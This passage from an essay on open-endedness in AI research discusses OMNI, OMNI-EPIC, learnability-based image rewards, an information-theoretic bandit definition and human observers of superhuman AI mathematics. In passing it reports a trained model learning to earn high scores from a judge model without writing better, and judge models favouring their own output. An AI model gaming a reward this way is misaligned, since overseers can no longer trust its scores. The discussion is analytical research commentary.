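They also use the term for a system that observes itself and improves from what it sees. Their examples include AlphaGo's self-play and a person who has a series of insights, each of which surprises her and helps her reach the next. The observer here need not represent anyone else. The person's colleagues might already know everything she discovers, and she could still be open-ended from her own point of view. So a self-observing system may have its own standard, but meeting that standard means less to everyone else.

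Hughes and colleagues suggest another use for language models, as outside judges of whether a sequence of artifacts is novel and learnable. It is reasonable to use a model either to steer a system or to evaluate it. But if researchers use the same model for both, a good result may show only that the system's artifacts meet the criteria already used to steer it.

### Choosing among existing tasks

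*OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2023), whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, starts from a problem with training agents on many tasks. An agent can learn countless tasks that nobody would think worth learning, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Choosing tasks by learning progress (how much the agent's success rate is changing) removes those that are too easy or too hard but leaves these minor variations.

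*OMNI* chooses training tasks using both the agent's learning progress and a language model's judgment of what is interesting. The program first weights each task by the agent's learning progress on it. It then shows the model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting and which are boring. If the model calls a task boring, the program multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. Even if a boring task has ten times the learning progress of an interesting one, the program is still 100 times as likely to pick the interesting one for training.

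Zhang and colleagues tested this method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions; and AI2-THOR, a simulation of household rooms. They compared it with choosing every task equally often and with choosing tasks by learning progress alone.

| Environment | Tasks learned, equal picking | Tasks learned, learning progress | Tasks learned, *OMNI* |
|---|---|---|---|
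| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The model's judgments clearly changed what the agents learned, and improved it if learning more tasks counts as an improvement. It is harder to tell whether those judgments were right, because the researchers wrote the "oracle" of interesting tasks used for comparison, so an agent that matched it would have matched their taste.

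Editing the prompt changed what the model counted as interesting. Agents learned 307 tasks under one wording and 393 under the other. The same tasks were available in both cases, so this is good evidence that whoever writes the prompt influences the result.

### Inventing the tasks as well

*OMNI* could choose only among kinds of task that people had already defined. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also lets language models write the tasks. The learner is a simulated robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The archive starts with three tasks written by the researchers: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.

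Each round, the program picks a task at random from the archive. It retrieves similar tasks, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn, and shows them to Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic. It instructs the model to propose a next task that the robot could learn and that is interesting, which means novel, creative, surprising or "useful according to humans". The model then writes code for the simulated world, the robot's reward and the test of whether the robot has succeeded.

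OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges the result. It sees the new task alongside the ten most similar tasks in the archive. The prompt lets it call a task interesting if the task is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful according to humans. Any one of these is enough. The model gives its reasons, then answers yes or no.

If the answer is no, the program discards the task and generates another. If the answer is yes, it trains the robot on the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive as a stepping stone for later ones. If it fails, the program revises the task and tries again. A task that the robot still can't learn goes into the archive as a failure, so that the first model can avoid generating similar ones.

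In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, GPT-4o, acting as a yes-or-no judge, rejected only one of 23 tasks. The robot learned 16 of the others and failed at 6. Most of the selection must have happened earlier, when the first model proposed tasks, so a critic looking for the hidden objective has more reason to examine that step than the judge.

The researchers compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that skipped the second judge and didn't mention interest in its prompts. To measure variety, they had a separate model turn each task into a point on a map, divided the map into cells and counted the occupied ones. The runs were long and used no robot, and the researchers assumed that every task could be learned. The full system covered significantly more cells than either of the others. Three runs of each version is very few for a test of significance,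 although the result held for every cell size they tried.

In runs with a robot, the researchers counted the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually learned, and that a foundation model rated as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored higher than both controls over five runs each, and its count was still rising at the end. The interest condition partly repeats the system's own filter, which is the problem with using a model both to steer a system and to evaluate it. But the full system also scored higher without that condition, so asking for interesting tasks did help the robot learn more, whether or not the models' idea of interest was a good one.

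Faldor and colleagues call the steady rise a new high-water mark for the field, but add that they observed it only for as long as they could afford to run the system. Each run covered only about two dozen tasks, so the runs provide little evidence of what would happen after thousands.

In one variation, the researchers stopped asking Claude for tasks of suitable difficulty and asked only for interesting ones. The robot learned none of the tasks in that run, so Claude's judgments of what was interesting evidently did not predict what a beginner could learn.

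"Learnable" in *OMNI-EPIC* also refers to whether the robot can learn a task, not to an observer's predictions as in the 2024 definition. *OMNI-EPIC* did not measure whether earlier tasks made later ones easier to predict, but earlier tasks did help the robot learn later ones. It learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks when it started each new one with a policy trained on an earlier task, compared with 36.8% when it started from scratch.

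### Rewarding an image for being learnable

In *OMNI-EPIC*, learnability is an instruction in a prompt that a model interprets. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) turns learnability into a number that a program can maximise. Ren proposes that an image is creative for an observer if it is unfamiliar at first but the observer can learn it quickly.

The method has two parts. A Creator generates a candidate image, c, and an Appraiser tries to predict it. The Appraiser's prediction error at first sight is L₀(c). The Appraiser then trains on that one image for T steps, which lowers its error to L_T(c), and the Creator's reward is the fall:

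R(c) = L₀(c) − L_T(c).

The program calculates how a small change to the Creator's input would alter this reward, taking account of how the Appraiser would learn from the changed image, then adjusts the input to increase the reward. The Creator is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. Its weights stay frozen, and the program changes only the starting noise or the numerical form of the text prompt.

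In the first experiments, the Creator had learned to draw handwritten digits, and the Appraiser was a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The simple reward didn't work well here, because a very noisy image starts with such a large error that even partial learning produces a large fall. Some invented numbers show the difficulty:

| Image | Error before | Error after | Fall | Fall as a share of first error |
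|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digit | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar letter | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 83% |
| Noise | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 40% |

Ranked by the size of the fall, the noise wins. Ranked by the relative fall, the familiar digit wins, and Ren found in practice that this second measure did favour familiar images. To put the unfamiliar letter first, Ren multiplied the fall by two further terms:

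R(c) = (L₀ − L_T) · exp(−(L₀ − μ)²/2σ²) · exp(−L_T/τ).

The first exponential is largest when the initial error is close to a chosen value μ, and σ sets the tolerance around μ. The second penalises images that the Appraiser still can't reconstruct after training, and τ controls the strength of the penalty. Ren had to choose μ, σ and τ, so the formula contains a preferred amount of unfamiliarity that the Appraiser didn't learn.

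With these terms in place, the reward ranked Greek and Korean characters above digits blended with noise, even when both were equally unfamiliar at first. Ren then checked whether the fall in error affected the ranking or whether the preference for a certain initial error determined it alone. Among images with similar initial errors, the fall had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the full reward, while the preference term had one of −0.10. This shows which part of the formula determines the ranking, but the fall is itself a factor in the reward, and we can't infer from the result whether people would rank the images the same way.

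The program produced unfamiliar shapes that looked as if someone had drawn them with a pen. With random noise added to its input, the Creator still drew ordinary digits. Pushing its images away from the known digits made them unfamiliar, but the Appraiser couldn't learn them. Only Ren's method produced images that were both unfamiliar and learnable, as expected when the same Appraiser supplies both the reward and the measurement.

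The second set of experiments was a fairer test and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The Appraiser was based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It could adjust a small part of its text side, and the reward was the improvement in the match. Other models evaluated the results. For each of 20 prompts, Ren generated 1,000 ordinary images and measured how far each new image lay from the nearest of them. A separate model judged whether the new images still showed what the prompt described. With a moderate limit on how much the Appraiser could adjust, the images that passed this check lay about 4.6 times as far from the ordinary set as ordinary images lay from one another. They included a lion made of autumn leaves and a daisy whose petals dissolved into ink strokes, although the prompts asked only for photos.

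This made the images less relevant. Only 27% passed the check, compared with 96% of ordinary images. Simpler methods did about as well by these measures. With a tighter limit, 62% of Ren's images passed, at a typical distance of 0.41. Weakening the generator's attention to its prompt did slightly better, with 64% passing at a typical distance of 0.47. Ren replies that those images were blurry and washed out, which neither measure captures.

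Here a program calculates an observer-relative form of learnability and searches for inputs that increase it, which makes learnability an objective in the ordinary engineering sense. The critique therefore applies more directly to this system than to anything in the 2024 definition. Ren resets the Appraiser before each candidate, so it judges every image as if it were the first it had seen. For a given prompt and Appraiser, the reward is therefore a fixed function of the image, and one could in principle score every possible image and find the best.

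Ren points out that many images can earn a high reward and that different random starts lead to different results. Both points are true, but they mean that much of the variety comes from the random starts. If the program produced the same leaf lion every day for a year, the Appraiser would score it just as highly each time because it has no memory of earlier images, whereas an observer with a memory would score the repeats lower. Ren suggests giving the Appraiser a memory in future work, which would bring the method closer to Schmidhuber's observer, for which data stop being interesting once it has learned to compress them.

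Even then, the two ideas of learnability would differ. Ren's Appraiser learns the current image, whereas the 2024 definition requires each artifact to help predict later ones. An image can be easy to memorise without helping to predict the next one.

### Whose idea of interest?

A judge's standard could belong to any of several parties. A useful test is to ask, for each one, what would change if it had acted differently.

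The usual view is that a language model's sense of what is interesting comes from the people whose writing trained it. Faldor and colleagues say that the model has distilled this sense from internet data. This is plausible, because the prompt leaves words such as "creative" undefined, and the model has to get their meaning from somewhere. But these people never agreed on a standard, and most of them were not writing about which tasks a robot should practise. The model has learned at best a rough summary of many tastes, weighted towards people who write a lot online.

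After training a model on text, the company that built it usually tunes it to give answers that the company or its raters prefer. This tuning could easily affect the model's judgments of what is interesting. One could test this by giving the same prompt to differently tuned versions of one model. Neither *OMNI* paper reports such a test, so it is unknown how much of the standard comes from the companies.

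The case for the prompt's author is stronger. Editing the prompt in *OMNI* changed what the agents learned, and the prompt in *OMNI-EPIC* does much more than ask for interesting tasks. For example, it rules out mazes and any task that requires the robot to pick up objects, so the absence of mazes from an archive is not evidence of whether people like them. The prompt also states that tasks may be fun to watch, which is a sensible aim for a demonstration but not obviously for a curriculum.

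In both *OMNI* systems the researchers were also the users, so the experiments can't separate the two roles. Ren's image generator can, because a user who types "a photo of a daisy" has stated a target, and the search moves away from it whenever the Appraiser rewards this. At the setting where only 27% of images passed the relevance check, a reward designed by someone else had mostly overridden the user's request.

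Ren's judgment of the results also helped decide which observer the formula would contain, though Ren doesn't appear in the formula. In early trials, Appraisers built on some other models produced degenerate images, and Ren chose CLIP instead.

The standard of interestingness in *OMNI-EPIC* comes from several sources. The researchers wrote part of it, and the rest came from the language model's training data and the companies that trained it, in proportions that nobody has measured. A critic who says that the researchers moved their objective into the judge is right about the part they wrote. For the rest, it would be more accurate to say that they used a standard they hadn't inspected.

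### Do the models agree with people?

If a language model is to stand in for people, its judgments should resemble theirs, but the papers behind these systems offer little evidence that they do.

Faldor and colleagues had 50 participants watch videos and judge whether the robot had completed its task. Their answers matched the system's automatic check for success 72.7% of the time. The researchers did not ask whether the tasks were interesting, so this figure doesn't measure agreement about interest. If people and the system disagree about a quarter of the time on whether a robot reached a platform, we shouldn't assume that they agree on something as vague as interest.

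Ren states that the work did not test whether people find the images creative. *What makes a theorem interesting?* found the same gap in other systems that use a foundation model to judge what is interesting.

Language models that evaluate text tend to favour their own output over text from other sources. This is a bias in judging quality, and a model that has it might still share people's sense of what is interesting. But the same bias would be harmful in a system where one model both proposes artifacts and judges them. The model would approve whatever resembled its own work, the archive would fill up with similar artifacts, and later proposals would build on them.

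*OMNI-EPIC* is partly protected against this because one company's model proposes the tasks and another's judges them. The protection is incomplete, since both models were presumably trained on much of the same text and may share tendencies. Using a single model for both roles would remove the protection.

A judge doesn't have to match human taste to be useful. In the work on alignment failures described earlier, filtering by a model's ratings of surprise helped an AI agent find better ways to reduce flattery, and the researchers could confirm this with a separate benchmark. A fully open-ended system has no such benchmark for interest, so if its judge drifts away from what people care about, the drift may not lower any score.

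Zhang and colleagues propose using human feedback to correct the model's judgements of what is interesting. They mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people start to optimise for it. Human feedback would replace part of the model's unexamined standard with the opinions of known people, but it would be slow, and the result would depend on whom the researchers asked.

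### A frozen judge with a growing archive

A defender of *OMNI-EPIC* can answer the critique much as Lehman and Stanley did for novelty search. The judge compares each proposal with earlier tasks, so its verdict depends on what has already happened. A bridge with moving segments is new at first, but after the robot has learned to cross it, the same proposal should count as a repeat. No task can remain interesting permanently under this test, so the judge has no end state.

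We can write the verdict as J(task, archive). The models' weights and prompts stay the same during a run, and their temperature is set to zero, so they choose the most likely next word instead of sampling at random. J is therefore very nearly a fixed function, but its verdict on a task can change as the archive changes. The outcome isn't settled in advance either, since Faldor and colleagues found that runs with the same three starting tasks produced noticeably different later tasks.

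The defence rules out only an end state. The critic can accept it and still say, correctly, that J is an unchanging standard that determines what the robot trains on.

It also depends on the judge responding to history, which the prompt only partly requires. Novelty depends on what came before, but a task can be useful or fun to watch even if it repeats an earlier one. Since any one of these qualities is enough for approval, a judge that followed the prompt literally could approve an exact copy of an old task. GPT-4o may well reject such a copy, but it would be relying on its own judgment rather than the instructions.

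The judge also sees only the ten most similar tasks. This should be enough to catch a near-copy, but it wouldn't reveal that, say, 400 of the last 500 tasks had involved moving platforms. A person who had watched the whole run would find that tedious. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the generator could alternate forever between kinds of task that the judge keeps rejecting. They think this is unlikely because the process has random elements, and they expect the risk to shrink as models become able to read more of the archive at once.

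A deeper limit is that a model with frozen weights can pick up an unfamiliar concept from the ten tasks it is shown, but does not retain it when the program shows it a different ten. The researchers who studied Stringmol, by contrast, invented new categories when the old ones stopped working. If the archive came to contain something as strange as strings that check each other for passwords, the judge would have to recognise what was new about it afresh each time, using only its training and a few examples. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the models might generalise well beyond human data as the archive grows, and leave the question to future research.

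If the judge can't do this, the system could keep producing tasks that the judge accepts while missing everything the judge can't recognise as interesting. To an observer with the same blind spots, this would look like continued success.

Builders could periodically replace the judge with a newer model. The standard would then change during the run, and the system might begin to keep things it used to throw away. But those changes would come from the company that trained the new model, possibly for reasons unrelated to what the system had discovered.

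## A 2026 definition that replaces the observer with a reward

Nobody has fully inspected the standard a language model uses to judge interest. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, by Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy (2026), avoids this problem by leaving interest out. It defines open-endedness by whether an agent can keep increasing its reward by learning more. Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learnability, the conditions set by Hughes and colleagues, don't show whether an agent can improve. A random walk, for example, meets both conditions without getting better at anything.

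The 2026 definition applies to environments, whereas the 2024 definition applies to systems that produce artifacts. An environment is open-ended if some agent could keep learning useful things in it at a steady rate, even if most agents would not.

### How much a reward costs in information

The definition covers a simple class of environments called bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the agent doesn't know beforehand. The agent therefore has to divide its time between trying actions to learn about them and using the best one it has found.

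For any level of average reward, we can ask how much someone would need to know about the environment to reach it. Zhu and Van Roy call the smallest sufficient amount the bit-equivalent. If θ stands for everything unknown about the environment and A for the chosen action, the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

B(ρ) = the lowest possible I(θ; A), among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average.

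The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action A reveals about the environment θ. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and all logarithms here are natural.

Suppose one of four slot machines always pays 1, the others pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A player who picks at random earns 0.25 on average and needs no information. A player who always picks the right machine earns 1 and needs log 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. Being right half the time takes about 0.14 nats. Doubling every payout would double the rewards but not change the information needed.

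Zhu and Van Roy score an agent by converting its expected reward in each round into its bit-equivalent and averaging the results over the first T rounds. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T.

### Why ordinary bandits fail

With a finite number of actions, the average can never exceed the logarithm of that number. The player only needs to know which machine to use, and identifying one machine out of 1,000 takes at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The limit holds even if the player learns far more than that. For example, if a machine's payment can be any number between 0 and 1 and arrives without noise, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places. This is technically an infinite amount of information, but almost none of it helps the player choose.

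Infinitely many machines don't help if their average payments are independent draws from the same distribution. After T rounds a player has tried at most T machines, and since the untried ones all look alike, we can number the machines in the order the player tries them. Naming the best of the first T then takes at most log T nats. This bound is 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds and 13.8 after a million, so it grows much more slowly than T.

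If the payments follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, a patient player in this second environment could keep finding better machines forever. The environment still isn't open-ended by this definition, because Zhu and Van Roy require useful information to keep arriving at a steady rate. The 2024 novelty condition is less strict here because it allows each new record to exceed the last by less and less.

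### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does meet their definition, called the insatiable linear bandit. It works like a shop whose owner chooses a finite set of products to stock each day from an endless catalogue. Each stocked product adds a fixed, possibly negative amount to the day's profit, and the owner sees only the day's total plus random noise. The products' values are the components of θ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. Stocking an unknown product therefore loses 1 on average, and only about 16% of products are profitable.

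An owner who knew only the sign of each product's value would stock the profitable ones. A product is profitable with probability 0.159 and then earns about 0.525 on average, so knowing its sign is worth 0.159 × 0.525, or about 0.083, in expected reward. The sign is the answer to a yes-or-no question and carries

−0.159 log 0.159 − 0.841 log 0.841 ≈ 0.44 nats.

An expected reward of 10 by this route takes about 10/0.083, or 120, products and about 53 nats.

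This is an upper bound on the bit-equivalent, because choosier rules need less information to earn the same reward. An owner who stocks only products worth more than 1 must consider about 320 of them to earn 10, but needs only about 35 nats because she is almost certain to reject each one. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats under any rule, so the bit-equivalent of 10 is between 20 and about 35 nats. An agent whose reward grows steadily must therefore use steadily more information.

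### Learning the catalogue a little at a time

Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, fails in this shop. In each round the agent draws a random guess at all the unknown values from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. This works well in ordinary bandits because the agent sometimes tries actions it is unsure about and gradually stops trying bad ones. But here infinitely many products are always untried, and each has a 16% chance of a positive guess, so the agent would try to stock infinitely many products, which the rules don't allow.

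Limiting the catalogue to its first M products makes the method usable but can lead to large expected losses. With 1,000 untried products, the agent would stock about 159. Its guesses are unrelated to the products' true values, so its expected loss is 1 on each, or about 159 in total. As M grows, the expected loss grows without limit. Keeping M small and fixed avoids such losses but limits what the agent can use. With 100 products, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, so its average bit-equivalent can never exceed 100 log 2, or about 69 nats.

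Zhu and Van Roy's solution, truncated Thompson sampling, lets the limit grow. They divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and the number of products the agent considers in each period is a small fixed fraction of the period's length. This gives the agent time to learn about the products on its list before the list doubles. Its total reward eventually grows in proportion to T², so its average reward per round grows in proportion to T. Since each unit of reward requires at least 2 nats, the average bit-equivalent also grows linearly.

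The proof allows only a very cautious schedule, with at most about one product for every 18,000 rounds in a period, so it doesn't show that the method would be fast in practice. But no agent can achieve faster than linear growth, because each round yields only one noisy number to learn from.

### A fixed objective without an end state

Zhu and Van Roy state that the owner's objective is profit, and the rule that turns a selection of products into a profit never changes. Yet no selection is best, because the catalogue always contains another profitable product to add. So a fixed objective doesn't imply an end state. AlphaGo didn't settle whether it does, because a perfect player would have had nothing left to improve.

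Critics who say that an open-ended process can have a fixed objective are therefore right about this one, and its designers would agree. But the criticism is much weaker if the objective can keep an agent learning forever. The insatiable bandit is a counterexample to the critics' further claim that the search must eventually converge on something or run out of things to learn.

It is also a counterexample to the strongest version of the case against objectives, that no single fixed goal can keep a search going. But it doesn't address Lehman and Stanley's main worry, which was about misleading stepping stones. Each product's value in the shop doesn't depend on what else is in stock, so the owner never has to keep an unprofitable product because a later success depends on it.

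Van Roy had already studied endless learning under a fixed reward in *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024), which describes a teacher who pays a student for reciting the digits of π. Longer sequences earn more if correct and lose more if wrong. The formal version uses an unknown sequence of whole numbers. In one setting, k correct numbers earn 2ᵏ and a wrong sequence of length k loses 2ᵏ⁻¹. A student who knows three numbers can safely earn 8 a day. Guessing a fourth earns 16 if the guess is right and loses 8 if it is wrong, and the best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Guessing therefore lowers the student's expected income that day, but a correct guess doubles the safe income on every later day. Arumugam and colleagues prove that a student who stops exploring is never optimal, and neither is one who only explores.

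This example isn't open-ended under the 2026 definition. The bit-equivalent depends on average reward, and a rare but very large reward can raise the average enormously. A student could average about 1,000 by always knowing ten numbers, for a reward of 1,024, or by knowing thirty numbers only once in a million days, for a reward of over a billion. The second method needs far less information on average. With still longer sequences at still rarer intervals, the information needed for any given average falls towards zero, so the bit-equivalent is zero at every level of reward. The definition therefore misses at least one environment where a fixed reward makes endless exploration worthwhile.

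### When performance levels off

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about fixed objectives. They argue that performance under any fixed purpose eventually levels off, so an open-ended intelligence must be able to change its purposes. Their proof assumes that more experience never lowers the best achievable performance and that performance has an upper limit, so the best achievable performance must converge. The reasoning is valid, but the insatiable linear bandit doesn't meet the second assumption, because the shop's profit has no upper limit.

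Many real purposes do have one, since a doctor can't cure more than 100% of her patients. Zhu and Van Roy also consider a bounded version of their bandit, in which the average reward for a selection with total value x is

1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The average reward approaches 1 but never reaches it. The proof covers a version without noise and uses an agent that tests one new product per round and keeps every profitable one. The agent's expected shortfall from 1 shrinks exponentially, with an upper bound that halves about every 12 rounds. But an average reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats, and one of 0.9999 at least 17. Each further tenfold cut in the shortfall adds 4.6 nats to this minimum, so the environment is open-ended.

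Performance in this version levels off exactly as Hegelich and colleagues predict, yet the agent can always learn something more that would improve it. Their proof shows that rewards stop rising noticeably, not that learning has to end. Still, further learning soon makes no practical difference. After about 200 rounds the expected reward is above 0.9999, and everything the agent learns from then on adds less than 0.0001 per round. This is much like the trivial case of the robot that keeps approaching its top speed.

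### Who supplies the reward?

Zhu and Van Roy specify the reward as part of the environment, so the definition doesn't say who should choose it or why. This choice can determine whether an environment counts as open-ended, just as the choice of loss function did for the random walk. Suppose a second owner takes over the same shop and cares only about the profit from the first product in the catalogue. Her only useful decision is whether to stock it, and the bit-equivalent of that decision never exceeds log 2, so the shop is no longer open-ended even though its catalogue is the same.

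Unlike the observer's loss in the 2024 definition, the reward also affects what the system does. An agent in the insatiable bandit learns about products only from the rewards it receives, so any agent that succeeds there must use the reward as a selection rule when choosing what to stock. The designer also chooses the schedule by which the agent considers more products, and Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that having to specify it may make the method fragile.

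The definition still depends partly on an observer, because the bit-equivalent measures information that someone lacks. Zhu and Van Roy take that someone to be the agent's designer before any interaction. A person who already knew the value of every product would need no information to reach any reward, so for her the bit-equivalent would always be zero. She is in much the same position as the alien in the aircraft example.

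In practice, a suitable reward is hard to find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained language models on writing and roleplay, with another model scoring the responses. They found that a scoring system that worked well at first could become unreliable during training. A model may learn to get high scores without writing better, or its responses may receive such similar scores that the reward no longer distinguishes better responses from worse ones. Neither problem arises for the insatiable bandit, because its reward is assumed to be exactly what the owner wants and to always distinguish a better selection from a worse one.

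Li and colleagues therefore had an AI agent review the scoring system every five training steps and propose changes. The program tested each proposal on recent responses and adopted it only if it corrected the problem while preserving useful distinctions. All three judges in the final evaluation rated the resulting models higher than those from four other training methods. This is evidence that revising a reward can work better than keeping it fixed, at least when the original reward is an imperfect stand-in for good writing.

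Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go further by using language models to invent the rewards. They write that in open-ended domains specifying the reward is "itself the bottleneck". Their system keeps a population of reward functions, each with a policy trained to maximise it. One language model uses every policy's performance under every reward to choose what to try next, and another writes the new reward as code. The system keeps a reward only if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than any other policy in the population and beats random behaviour.

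They tried this on simulated robots and on a card environment with no built-in task. The final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model, measured by how differently the policies performed across the rewards. The policies were also useful for ten card tasks that the researchers had set beforehand and kept out of the evolution. An agent that spent 10,000 practice games learning to switch among the policies did better than agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 games. But the runs lasted at most 15 generations, so they provide little evidence about whether the system could keep inventing useful rewards indefinitely.

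No single reward function governs a whole run of Habitats, but Bolouri and colleagues set a fixed survival rule that determines which rewards the system keeps. The system therefore still has a fixed selection rule, applied to rewards instead of behaviour. This rule is much less specific about what the agents should do than one that selects behaviour directly, since a reward for hoarding cards and one for discarding them can both survive.

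### What a reward leaves out

Requiring a reward rules out the random walk, but at least for now it also rules out many of the processes that made people interested in open-endedness. In Stringmol, for example, one could treat being copied as a string's reward, but how often a string is copied depends on which other strings are around, and these keep changing. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, and they say that extending it to environments that change or have a memory is an important next step.

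This restriction also removes the stepping stones, because actions in a bandit, unlike those in evolution, can't change what is possible later, though they can teach the agent something. The shop's owner keeps discovering more of a catalogue that was complete from the start.

The insatiable bandit is also rather dull, because the owner asks the same question about product 5,000 as about product 5, which is whether its value is positive. Anyone who rejects counting as a trivial case of open-endedness may want to reject the shop too. Hegelich and colleagues write that further experience under a fixed purpose "can refine existing distinctions but cannot generate new ones", which describes the owner's position well. She keeps learning which products are profitable but never needs a concept beyond profit and loss.

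New concepts are also difficult to reward. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a "verifier gap" between inventing a concept and being able to tell whether it is worth keeping. A drug may take years to test, but researchers know what success would look like. A concept such as entropy is harder to judge because many of the questions that make it valuable can't be stated until people have it, so a fixed test of performance on today's problems may give it little or no credit. Cao and Yang suggest that open-ended AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless concepts until a use appears.

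Such concepts may eventually increase a sufficiently long-term reward, but that doesn't help an agent decide which ones to keep before the reward arrives. This problem doesn't arise in the insatiable bandit, because a profitable product adds its full value on the first day.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, define open-endedness without a reward. They start with a small set of basic operations, such as comparing two things or retrieving something from memory, and rules for combining them. An open-ended system can search an unlimited space of solutions built from these parts, across many kinds of environment. They want a theory of what drives discovery when "no fixed objective is adequate", and propose that something is interesting if it expands what the system can build.

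This definition allows for new concepts, because a new basic operation can make many new combinations possible. But an unlimited space is easy to generate, since the number 1 and the rule "add one" produce every positive whole number. Momennejad and Raileanu ask for solutions that work across different environments, which should exclude counting. Somebody then has to decide which problems need solving and what counts as a solution.

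## Human observers of superhuman systems, tested on AI mathematics

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. Their definition accepts any observer, but for AI research they treat humans as pre-eminent, because they want artifacts that people will value. They also argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. These two positions conflict if AI becomes so capable that people can't follow what it does. Mathematicians faced a limited form of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems in a single day.

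### The argument, premise by premise

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superhuman system does a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. This takes knowledge that no human has yet, so the system can't get it by copying existing human data.
3. The system must therefore create knowledge itself, by proposing ideas, refuting some and refining others.
4. A system that keeps doing this produces artifacts that are novel and learnable.
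5. So a superhuman system is open-ended.

The first premise only defines "superhuman". The second is mostly reasonable but leaves out an easier route. A program that knew everything every specialist knows would beat each of them at a wide range of tasks, because no single person knows all of medicine, law and engineering. It could do this without knowing anything new to humanity as a whole.

Even if a system has to create new knowledge to become superhuman, it doesn't have to keep creating it afterwards. A copy of KataGo that no longer learns still plays Go better than any human. Hughes and colleagues could answer that a general system, unlike a Go program, will always face new problems. That is plausible in a changing world, but it is an extra premise. Without it, the argument is more informative about how to build a superhuman system than about what such a system must keep doing.

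The fourth premise raises a bigger problem because novelty and learnability exist only for an observer, and the first three premises don't specify who the observer is.

### Essential for whom?

The fourth premise is fairly convincing if the system observes itself, as the 2024 definition allows. A system that tests its own ideas presumably gets results it didn't expect and uses them to do better next time.

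The link between superhuman ability and open-endedness is much weaker when the observers are human. An amateur Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo keeps improving. Hughes and colleagues accept that, in general, systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. But then a superhuman system, one that does every task better than people do, could become too advanced for anyone to learn from and so stop being open-ended for humans.

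So the argument seems to shift between observers. The claim that a superhuman system must create knowledge is about the system's own learning, while the choice of humans as pre-eminent observers is about what people gain from it. Showing that the system learns doesn't guarantee that people gain anything.

One reply is that a system that does nearly everything better than people should also explain things better, and a better teacher could keep its students learning for longer. But even the best teacher would be of little use to students who forgot old lessons as fast as they learned new ones, like the Wikipedia reader with a full memory. A system that can explain its work also might not do so unless asked.

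Hughes and colleagues could instead make the narrower claim that a superhuman AI is worth having only if people can keep learning from it. Many people would agree, but this is a claim about which AI to build, and it doesn't rule out a superhuman AI that nobody learns from.

### Seven hundred papers in a day

OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot at the time.

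OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model received. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, and they call such repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

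One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, nobody could exclude zeros from any vertical strip of fixed width within that range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

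These results make outdated Hughes and colleagues' 2024 claim that the foundation models of the time were not open-ended. That claim concerned an observer who could model the training data. No person can model that much, so even a model that only recombined existing work could surprise people for a very long time. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned that the solutions to two such different problems both contained a construction he had used in his own work.

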